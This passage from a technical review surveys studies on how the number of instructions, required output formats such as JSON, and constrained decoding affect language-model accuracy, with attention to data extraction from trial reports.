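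Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) by about a third. A model that starts at 98% would drop to about 97%, which in the earlier example lowers the chance of getting all 30 requirements right from 55% to about 40%. Accuracy also depended on a rule's position in the list. The first eight rules did about equally well, but the odds for rules 65 to 128 were roughly a third of those for the first. This is the best evidence here for the load account, since nothing about the task made the later rules harder.

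Kutomanov condenses the results into an "instruction capacity" of about 37–38 rules at 95% correct. To calculate it, Kutomanov assigns each added rule a penalty, based on how much the longer list and the rule's place in it reduce the odds, and adds up these penalties until they use up the margin above 95%. The capacity is therefore not the list length at which a given replacement has a 95% chance of being right. On the same fitted curves, a single replacement in a list of 37 would almost certainly be right, at least near the start of a short text with few words to replace.

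The capacity depends heavily on those conditions, and falls to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing. One comparison gave GPT-4o mini eight rules each time but varied how much of the text needed replacing. The model made nearly all the replacements correctly when the text had 64 different words, but only about half when it had just eight, all of which needed replacing.

Requirements differ in difficulty and in how often they apply, so the trial prompt's fourteen requirements do not necessarily use 14/37 of a model's capacity. "Find every patient group" involves reading and judgement, while a word replacement is a lookup. "Write the date as YYYY-MM-DD" is one instruction, but it applies to every record that has a date. Kutomanov hopes to build a meter that expresses the load of any prompt in word-replacement units, but so far has only the calibration for one old model.

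In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini failed in a different way on a third of the tasks, by skipping lines, merging lines or stopping early. The odds of this rose about elevenfold with each doubling of the text's length, and they also rose with the share of words to replace. At a given length and share, extra rules did not change the odds. If an extraction fails in this way, shortening the document and the output should help more than shortening the instructions.

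Kutomanov also describes an experiment that is closer to binding. Wang and Sun had models read a stream of updates to named values and report the latest value for each name. With the length of the stream fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. The prompt had only one instruction throughout, but the number of pairings to keep apart grew. In an extraction task, that number depends on the records and fields in the document at least as much as on the wording of the prompt.

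### Formatting while doing another task

An extraction prompt also combines two kinds of work, extracting data and reformatting it. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested how well models follow a formatting instruction while doing another task. Mittal started with 90 writing prompts, each with one checkable instruction, such as using only capitals, and then appended a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or an article to summarise.

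o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 86–89% of the time without the second task, and adding it lowered compliance in every case. Mittal reports drops of 2–21%, though the individual results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. One arithmetic problem lowered compliance by 2.5 to 10.7 points, and five problems lowered it by 17 to 19.5. Harder tasks did not always lower compliance further; DeepSeek, for example, followed the instruction more often when given three problems than when given one.

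Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of the answer. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with a requirement to answer in JSON fell by 50 points for Llama and 17 for DeepSeek, but rose by 6 for o4-mini. Compliance with bans on commas or certain words barely fell. Each type of requirement had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal suggests that a ban applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of tokens of other work.

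Part of this loss has a simpler explanation: a person could easily have read some of the instructions as applying only to the first task. In one prompt, a rap song had to end with the word "Peace!" and nothing after it, and the added task was to summarise a news article. The model ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, which the checker counted as a failure. In another, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, but used commas in the arithmetic that followed. Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had completed the added task correctly, and many were of this sort. In an extraction prompt, the nearest equivalent of the "Peace!" rule is a requirement to stop after the last bracket. The format there plainly covers the whole answer, so less of the loss should carry over.

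When the instruction stood out at the top of the prompt and a reminder came at the end, compliance was 90% or more in every condition.

Mittal also reports interference in the other direction, with a formatting instruction lowering arithmetic accuracy. On single problems, adding the instruction lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek, and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. Mittal's headline figure for o4-mini is a much larger fall, from 93% to 27%, but it compares single problems without the instruction to chains of three problems with it. Mittal didn't test chains without the instruction, so it's unclear how much of that fall is due to formatting.

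The 27% is also suspicious because o4-mini scored 54% on chains of five. If formatting and arithmetic were competing for the same capacity, accuracy should have been lower on five problems than on three. Mittal's scorer compares the last number in the response with the correct answer, which suits single problems better than chains. The more believable losses are 3 to 11 points on single arithmetic problems, 6 to 10 on multiple-choice questions, and almost none on trivia.

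In a smaller experiment, Mittal gave models up to five formatting instructions at once. With no arithmetic to do, o4-mini met a single instruction every time and all five 55% of the time. When the prompt also included three arithmetic problems, it met all five 32.5% of the time. Llama met all five more often, 95% of the time without the arithmetic and 75% with it. Each figure is based on about 20 answers. Models met a word limit and a fixed number of bullet points together 15 to 22 percentage points less often than the average pair of instructions.

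### Newer models and a different kind of load

GPT-4o mini and o4-mini are old models, and newer ones may handle more requirements. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured a related limit in 205 models, including several from 2026. They gave each model a string of identical items and recorded the length up to which it usually counted them exactly. The median was 50 items. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. Between release years, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the length of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

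Dai and Fan studied counting identical items, which differs from following many instructions, and they don't claim that one predicts the other. Their result on reasoning is still relevant to drafting. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, it left the median count unchanged. But three models could follow chains of references or updates well beyond the length at which they lost count, because they could write down the current value at each step. Extraction is mostly like following these chains, since a model can write down "placebo: 122 patients" and look it up later.

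Two models also counted while doing a second task, which interfered little with the counting. Following a chain of references cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67% of its usual value. Applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit to 81%, but a text of similar length with no real second task cut it to 91%, and the difference could be due to chance. The other second tasks had no clear effect beyond that of the extra text.

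### How many of the fourteen requirements count

When schema mode enforces the field names, value types, "groups" key and JSON syntax, the probability p of meeting each of these requirements is close to 1. The model can still fail at locating, binding and normalising the values. Moving the enforced requirements to a second prompt can therefore improve the chance of meeting every requirement only if their presence makes the model worse at those three tasks.

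The number of values can grow without any change in the instructions. If each value has a 98% chance of being correct, all 15 values in the trial output will be correct 74% of the time. A report with 30 patient groups would need 150 values, and the chance that all of them are correct falls to about 5%. Spreading those groups over several calls helps only if each value is more likely to be correct in a shorter output.

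None of these experiments tested splitting a set of requirements across prompts. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt, for instance by splitting it, once it has about 40 simultaneous rules, but leaves testing that advice to future work. Mittal also suggests separate prompts for complex formats without testing them. The measurements make it plausible that splitting helps with long lists of rules, but they don't show whether asking for JSON reduces accuracy at all in a prompt the size of the trial example.

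## Whether asking for a format costs accuracy, and at which stage

Published estimates of what JSON costs vary widely, from a loss of 63 percentage points in one test to a gain of more than 13 in another. Lee and colleagues call this cost the format tax. For a given model and task,

format tax = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy when the prompt requires a format.

A positive tax means the format lowers accuracy. The loss can arise at two stages. The request for JSON may lead the model to write a different answer, or constrained decoding may block tokens the model would otherwise have written. A builder needs to know which stage causes the loss, because turning off constrained decoding won't help if the request alone lowers accuracy.

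### The first measurements and a rebuttal

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the first widely cited measurement of how a required format affects accuracy. It tested five models on three reasoning tasks: school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of four names, and working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. The required output had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The team averaged results over nine variants of each prompt to allow for the effect of wording. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems for four of the models.

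| Model | Plain text | "Answer in JSON" | JSON with the fields specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from specifying the fields, though some of it had little to do with mathematics. On this task, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers failed to parse, which would account for most of its 63-point loss. Parsing failures explain almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27-point loss, since only 0.1% of its answers failed to parse. On the last-letter task with JSON mode on, the same model always put the answer before the reasoning, so it answered without working anything out first.

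On four classification tasks, however, JSON mode was competitive with plain text, and it helped Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably when choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

In November 2024 the company .txt published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it offers an interface that constrains model output to a schema. Kurt mainly objected that the plain-text and JSON prompts were not comparable. Llama 3 8B had scored below 10% on the last-letter task in JSON mode. One of the prompts behind that score included the instruction "You must use the tool", but named no tool, listed no fields and never mentioned JSON.

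Kurt wrote a new prompt with the fields and a worked example, then ran it with and without constrained decoding. On the last-letter task, Llama scored 77% with the constraint and 73% without it. The scores were 78% and 77% on the maths problems, and 44% and 41% on the swaps. The differences are small (four points on the last-letter task is six questions out of 150), but there is no sign that the constraint reduced accuracy.

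Kurt also objected to the parser. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to pick the final answer out of each response. On one set of Llama's plain-text answers, a strict text pattern found the right answer 35% of the time, Haiku 57% and a more flexible pattern 61%. Kurt is right that the plain-text scores depended on a second model's help, and a builder who needs parseable output should take that extra step into account. But it doesn't explain the accuracy lost by asking for a format, because a better parser would have raised the plain-text score here and widened the gap.

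Kurt's rebuttal also covers less than its headline suggests. Castillo (2024) noted in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that Kurt's "unstructured" prompts for the maths and last-letter tasks also asked for JSON, so Kurt tested the effect of the decoder but not the effect of asking for JSON. When Castillo rewrote the unstructured prompts to ask for prose, Llama 3 8B's only loss from structured output was still just half a point on the maths task.

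GPT-4o mini did lose accuracy on the swaps task. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% in schema mode. With three examples, it scored 92.7% and 65.9%. On the other two tasks, the gaps were under two points. Better prompts therefore removed most of the accuracy loss that Tam and colleagues had measured, but a large loss remained on the swaps task.

### No significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

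Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, took more care to make the prompts comparable. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks, including the three above, and asked for output in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML (another text format for data). They always asked for the reasoning before the answer. To separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions, they repeated each task with five system prompts that gave the model different roles, such as teacher, chef or detective.

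For each task and format, a statistical test compared the questions that GPT-4o got right only in plain text with those it got right only in the format. Yuan and colleagues found "no causal impact" in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 are really 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of significance, 5% and 10%. The format had a significant effect in three of the 24:

- JSON lowered accuracy on the swaps from 99.2% to 96.5%.
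- YAML lowered accuracy at predicting whether code compiles from 83.1% to 79.1% (significant only at the 10% threshold).
- YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

Even these may be flukes, because 24 tests at the 10% threshold would produce two or three significant results on average if the format never mattered. But a non-significant result doesn't prove the format has no effect, especially in a small sample. The code task had 200 questions, and a loss of four points just missed the 5% threshold. A task on managing computer networks had only 40, and a rise from 25% to 33% with JSON wasn't significant. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't lose much accuracy on most of these tasks, but it only weakly rules against losses of two or three points.

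The same team found bigger effects in some other models. JSON lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the swaps task from 98.5% to 85.9%, while o3, a reasoning model, lost nothing on the three tasks they gave it. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, even though Yuan and colleagues counted only the questions it had answered in valid JSON. The swaps task also caused GPT-4o mini's loss in Castillo's test. That task requires a model to keep track of which object belongs to which person, which is closer to binding than anything the other tasks require.

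### What constrained decoding does to the probabilities

Whether the decoder could cause such losses depends on how it changes the model's choices. At each step, constrained decoding replaces the model's probability for the next token, p(x_t | x_<t), with

p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × [1 if the grammar allows x_t next, otherwise 0].

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the software scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens until they add up to 1.

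Suppose the model has reached the placebo group's country code in the trial output. The schema requires two letters, but the model is undecided between the two-letter code AT, the three-letter code AUT and the full name. With invented probabilities, the step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AU | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| AT | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Austria | 0.20 | 0 |

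The grammar allows AU because it is two letters long. Without the grammar, the model would usually continue it to AUT, since after AU it gives T a probability of 0.98 and the closing quotation mark 0.02. The grammar blocks T, which raises the probability of the closing quotation mark to 1. As a result, the output is AU, the code for Australia, 62.5% of the time.

The trouble is that the mask checks one token at a time and takes no account of how likely the model is to finish validly after it. The alternative is to sample from the model's own distribution over valid outputs:

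p_valid(x) ∝ p(x) × [1 if the whole output x fits the grammar, otherwise 0].

Here p(x) is the probability of the complete output. In the example, AU followed by a closing quotation mark has a probability of 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. If the model always closes the quotation after AT, the probability of that output is 0.30. Scaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 3% for AU and 97% for AT. Both methods guarantee a valid code, but one usually gives Australia and the other nearly always gives Austria.

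The second method is hard to use in practice. A program could let the model write freely and discard every invalid output, which gives exactly the right distribution but may take a huge number of attempts. Researchers have developed approximations, called grammar-aligned decoding. These are based on the assumption that token-by-token masking causes most of the loss, which Lee and colleagues set out to test.

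### The same prompt with and without the constraint

A study published in April 2026 tested ten models, six open and four closed, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three tasks tested reasoning, with 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, and the fourth was writing. Thinking mode was off in the main comparison.

The design deals with most objections to earlier work. Each prompt showed the model the grammar, worked examples or both, so Kurt's complaint about missing instructions doesn't apply. The output had a reasoning field as well as an answer field. An answer could count as correct even if its format was broken, so formatting errors weren't mistaken for wrong answers. On the maths problems, a scoring program repeatedly failed to recognise correct answers in unfamiliar markup, so the team replaced it with a language model that compared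 each answer with the answer key. That change alone cut the measured accuracy loss from formatting on maths from 10.1 points to 6.6.

In their most important test, they ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. The table shows the average change from free-form accuracy across the three reasoning tasks and four formats, so negative numbers are losses.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
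|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

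For the six open models, most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the prompt alone caused a loss. Constrained decoding had a significant effect of its own in 15 and was the only cause in three. When the prompt contained both the grammar and examples, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

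The count of 36 out of 39 understates the decoder's effect, because small effects are harder to detect than large ones. In the averages, enforcement accounts for nearly 30% of the total loss, and the split is the same for JSON. Accuracy fell from 61.5% in free form to 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and to 54.3% when the decoder also enforced it. In a few cases, enforcement lowered accuracy much more. On the maths problems, SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points when asked for JSON and 22.8 when the decoder also enforced it.

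Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding would be unlikely to recover more than the smaller part of the average loss. Failure to follow the format doesn't explain the larger part either, because enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% without making the answers more accurate.

In writing tasks, too, asking five models for LaTeX lowered their quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The judge was another language model, which might have scored the responses lower because of the markup itself. When Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the prose judged again, the scores hardly changed.

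### Models that lost nothing, and cases where structure helped

Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, and often gained some. The exception, GPT-5 nano, is the oldest of the four. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also reports that a format can be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weak ones. Lee and colleagues tested only the smaller or faster models of three providers, so their results don't show that every recent closed model keeps its accuracy.

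GPT-5.4 nano's average loss of 15.9 points with enforcement comes entirely from formats other than JSON, since it averaged slightly above its free-form score with enforced JSON. With enforced XML, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, and it wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solutions. Its predecessor scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. In this case the decoder is clearly the cause, because GPT-5.4 nano lost only 2.7 points when asked for XML without enforcement.

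Some of the gains from structure reflect problems with the free-form answers more than benefits of the format. SmolLM3 scored 22.9% on the four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost any change could help. In free form, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed the answers to 16% of the logic puzzles without any reasoning, which a required reasoning field prevented. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form puzzle answers by filling in a table before it had worked out the clues, whereas JSON made it reason first.

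The gains for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on the puzzles look more genuine. They were mostly between 4 and 13 points, and Lee and colleagues found, in a sample of 100 cases per model, that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. A template seems to have helped these models work through the clues in order. Neither model showed a similar benefit on the science questions, so builders can't count on a template to help with other tasks.

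### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that some output grammars must limit what a model can do. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so if the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to finish its whole computation in a single pass.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model limited to a finite set of outputs can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can handle. One problem outside that class is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NL, which most theorists doubt. The route can get longer as the network grows, while the model's number of layers stays the same. This limit disappears if the model can write intermediate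 steps, because for any step-by-step procedure, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out by writing one step per token.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The grammar allows only finitely many different outputs.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- TC⁰ and NL are different, which nobody has proved.
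- Decoding is deterministic.

The result also concerns inputs of every size taken together, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on a particular small network or that it can't divide 78 by 12 in a single pass. It shows only that a model able to use the intermediate steps exists, and a given trained model may not use them well.

The first assumption excludes many JSON schemas, because an unrestricted text field allows infinitely many outputs. Banerjee and colleagues leave that case open. Their argument gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy if the text field comes first and the model uses it to reason. It therefore fits the GPT-3.5 Turbo result, where the model wrote its answer before its reasoning, much better than the results of Lee and colleagues, whose formats included a reasoning field. The argument also applies without a constrained decoder, since a model that obeys a prompt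 to return only "yes" or "no" has just as little room to reason.

The experiments in the same paper support this reading. Nine open models turned maths word problems into formulas, with or without written reasoning first. The averages over the nine models are:

| Method | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, no constraint | 27.0% |
| Constrained to a formula from the first token | 28.3% |
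| Free reasoning, no constraint | 31.6% |
| Free reasoning, then a constrained formula | 36.7% |

When the model answered without reasoning, the constraint did not lower accuracy on average. In the fourth method, CRANE, the model writes freely until it produces a marker that opens a formula, and the decoder then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. CRANE did best, partly because it made fewer syntax errors than unconstrained reasoning.

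Enforcement helped even more when the models had to translate sentences into formal logic for a program to check. The grammar for that task allowed reasoning in comments. All three models scored 0.5 to 9.4 points higher with the constraint than with free reasoning. The program can't check a formula with a syntax error, so a correct answer required correct syntax.

### Why the request alone lowers accuracy

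Lee and colleagues changed the format request while keeping the questions the same, and their experiment showed that the request lowers accuracy in many open models. The explanation of how it does so is still an inference.

Their main clue is the length of the answers. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free form became wrong most often when the structured version was much shorter or much longer (over 40% of the time at the extremes), and least often when the two lengths were similar. The pattern was nearly the same whether or not the format was enforced, which again suggests that the loss comes from asking for the format.

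Response lengths are correlated with errors, but nobody has controlled length directly to test whether it causes them. A format could plausibly cause more wrong answers by leading the model to skip steps, but a hard question might also produce both an erratic length and a wrong answer.

Chance also inflates the rate at which answers change. Lee and colleagues took one answer per question, at a setting that lets a model answer differently each time. When the prompt requested a format without enforcing it, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free form became wrong. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so that is a loss of about 15 points. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 points' worth of answers must have gone from wrong to right. Many of these changes would probably also occur between two free-form runs, but the study doesn't compare two such runs.

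Most of the accuracy loss disappeared when a model could reason in thinking mode first, or answer freely and format the result in a second call. This is better evidence that formatting disrupts the visible reasoning, although it doesn't show that formatting does so by shortening it.

*ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of errors in tool use, offers an older, opposite hypothesis that extra spaces, colons and indentation make structured output longer and leave a smaller share of the tokens for the task itself. The finding that most structured answers are shorter is evidence against this as a general explanation, though extra punctuation could still matter in an output with many fields.

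Yuan and colleagues suspect two other causes, training on schemas and constrained decoding. Their main experiments can't support the second, because the researchers only asked for the format in the prompt and never enforced it. It is also unclear why newer closed models are resistant. Lee and colleagues mention special training, more general training and scale as possible reasons, but they can't check because the providers keep the models' details secret. Their explanation for GPT-5.4 nano's collapse, that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON, is also a plausible guess.

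A request for a format can also change the content of a model's answers when the task needs little reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree." When the prompt asked for a data format instead of prose, the answers became more conventional. Their average surprisal, a measure of how unusual they were, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all of them towards the most common answer. This change isn't a loss of accuracy, because the more common answers were no less correct.

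### How far this applies to extraction

Most of these experiments involve reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. *Format Matters* (2026) comes closer to extraction, testing 13 open models on finding names in text and picking out the details of spoken requests. The choice between JSON, XML and a simple list of keys and values changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures compare structured formats with each other, not with free text.

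The effect of enforcing the format is easier to judge. In the office-email test by Tenckhoff and colleagues, adding schema mode to a prompt that already contained the schema lowered the share of entirely correct outputs by less than one percentage point. This comparison doesn't show how much the request for JSON had already reduced accuracy.

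## How the loss depends on the model, the task and the schema

With the same JSON format, one model can lose two in five of its correct answers while another loses none. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan attributes the difference to spare capacity. A model that solves a problem easily can also handle the format, but one near its limit gets worse at the problem when it also has to write JSON.

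### Separating the format from a longer prompt

A request for JSON usually comes with a schema, which makes the prompt longer and often asks for more work. To separate these effects, Fan gave four models the same problems with four prompts:

- The free-form prompt (82 characters) asks the model to think step by step and give a number.
- The JSON prompt (1,774 characters) has fields for restating the problem, listing the known values, choosing a strategy, working through the steps with a check on each, and giving the answer.
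- The XML prompt (1,625 characters) asks for the same fields in XML.
- The detailed prose prompt (1,280 characters) asks for the same content under plain headings.

The gap between the detailed prose and JSON scores should show how much the JSON format reduces accuracy when both involve the same extra work. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard competition maths problems, and most figures are averages over three runs.

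| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |

Sonnet scores about 89% with every prompt. Haiku loses 36 points with JSON. Asking for the extra content, even in prose, accounts for 8 of those points, and requiring that content in JSON accounts for the other 28. For GPT-4o mini, the corresponding losses are about 9 and 19 points. Parsing errors don't explain these losses, because the scoring program used the last number in the answer whenever it couldn't parse the JSON.

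On 100 school maths problems, every model scored at least 90% when answering in free form, and switching to JSON raised or lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points.

### Running out of tokens, or failing with tokens to spare

Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit on answer length. Fan limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and when Haiku had to write JSON, it reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its JSON accuracy rose from 52.5% to 81.7%, and with 8,192 it reached 84.0%, less than five points below free form. That is also higher than its 80.7% in detailed prose, so little of the 28-point "format" loss seems to come from JSON syntax itself. Haiku's reasoning is wordy. On problems that both Claude models solved in free form, it typically wrote 665 tokens, compared with Sonnet's 94.

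GPT-4o mini, by contrast, never reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Its JSON answers were typically longer than its free-form ones (852 tokens against 752), although some of those tokens were field names and restatements. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order competes with the mathematics, because the model does both in the same stream of tokens.

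This "capacity" is inferred from behaviour, and nobody has measured it directly. Fan uses a model's free-form accuracy on other hard benchmarks as a stand-in. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, lower accuracy went with larger losses, but the correlation was moderate (0.50) and barely significant. It rises to 0.67 if Haiku's loss on the hard maths problems comes from the run with ample tokens.

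Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku and Sonnet are equally accurate in free form. Fan suggests that Sonnet has more capacity left over. This explanation would be circular if the only evidence of spare capacity were that JSON didn't reduce Sonnet's accuracy. Sonnet's short answers are some independent evidence, but they are also a simpler explanation for why it rarely ran out of tokens.

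Fan also classified the 81 cases in which one of three models solved a problem in free form but got it wrong in JSON. Reasoning steps were missing in 20 of Haiku's 35 cases, though an answer cut off by the token limit would also be missing steps. In 12 of its 21 cases, GPT-4o used the right approach but made an arithmetic error.

### Other tasks and stronger models

Outside mathematics, GPT-4o mini lost 8 points on logic puzzles, 19 on graduate-level multiple-choice questions and 24 on tracking objects through a series of swaps. The result on swaps, the task closest to binding, fits Fan's account poorly, because the model scored 90% on them in free form, about the level at which Fan expects a format to be harmless. Castillo also found large losses on swaps, as did Yuan and colleagues, so a format may reduce accuracy on this kind of task even when the model is good at it.

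A format can help with one subject and hurt with another. On the multiple-choice questions, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. The schema required an analysis of each option, which suits legal questions better than physics problems that need a long derivation. Each of these figures comes from a single run on 100 questions.

Stronger models may also lose a little accuracy on problems that are hard for them. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems when it had to answer in JSON, a net loss of seven problems that could be chance (p = 0.09). Opus also lost 4 points on 198 graduate-level science questions. The two results are statistically significant when pooled, but Fan pooled them after seeing them, and adding a third benchmark, on which JSON made no difference, makes the pooled result non-significant. With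 thinking mode on, Opus's JSON accuracy on the competition problems rose to 94.7%.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of editing text in images, also used matched prompts and found that the loss varied by model. Free-form answers scored 0.58 on average, and JSON answers scored about 0.04 lower. With JSON, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.087 and Claude's by 0.010.

Models can also lose accuracy at different stages. Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss in open models to the request for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open models on school maths, where asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

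### How much the schema asks for

A simple schema may not reduce accuracy even when a complicated one reduces it substantially. Fan tried four schemas on the hard maths problems. The minimal one has only an answer field, the light one adds a reasoning field, the medium one has an approach and a list of steps, and the heavy one is the 1,774-character schema from the main test.

| Model | Free-form | Minimal | Light | Medium | Heavy |
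|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |

The light schema lowered accuracy by less than a point for GPT-4o mini and not at all for the others. GPT-4o mini then lost about 11 points with each step up to a heavier schema. Because it had tokens left over, its results are the best evidence that a heavier schema causes a larger loss. They don't show which feature is responsible, since the heavier schemas have more fields, more nesting and longer instructions all at once.

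GPT-4o's drop to 17% with the minimal schema is a separate problem, because a schema with only an answer field leaves no room for reasoning. The other models lost at most about five points. They could hardly have solved such problems without writing out any reasoning, so they probably wrote some outside the JSON, despite being told not to.

Sonnet first scored 93% with the heavy schema, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Its free-form, light and medium scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. Even if that is the cause, the model Anthropic was then serving did lose accuracy with the heavy schema. Builders who find a format harmless therefore have reason to repeat the test from time to time.

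Accuracy also depends on how a builder requests JSON, mostly because some methods leave the model less room to reason. On the same problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% in free form, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the heavy schema in the prompt and 10% with a forced function call. These conditions did not enforce the same schema. JSON mode had none, so the model could arrange its reasoning as it liked, while in the forced calls it wrote only the function's arguments.

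When GPT-4o mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote out its reasoning before making the call in the same response, and it scored as well as it did in free form. Fan did not test schema mode or any other kind of constrained decoding.

### From mathematics to extraction

Extraction usually requires less reasoning because the model can copy most values. If formatting harms accuracy by competing with reasoning, the values most at risk in the trial report should be the ones the model has to work out, which are the placebo group's mean age and the three sample sizes.

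Few extraction studies can test this, because nearly all of them use structured output. Tan and colleagues, for example, required JSON for every query, so their results can't show how much the format contributed to the errors.

McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*. They had four older models find eleven respiratory symptoms in emergency department notes. They combined five prompts, ranging from a short role description to a full set of annotation rules, with two ways of processing text output and two of processing JSON. On 103 notes, each model's best combination of the 20 used JSON, although the best prompt varied. If text and JSON were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. Using each model's best combination, F1 on 202 new notes ranged from 81.7% for Llama 2 to 91.4% for GPT-4.

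This comparison includes the program that turned each answer into a table, so JSON may have done best partly because it is easier to parse. That is still an advantage for a developer who needs a table. The task also suited JSON because it had a fixed list of symptoms and no numbers or linked records.

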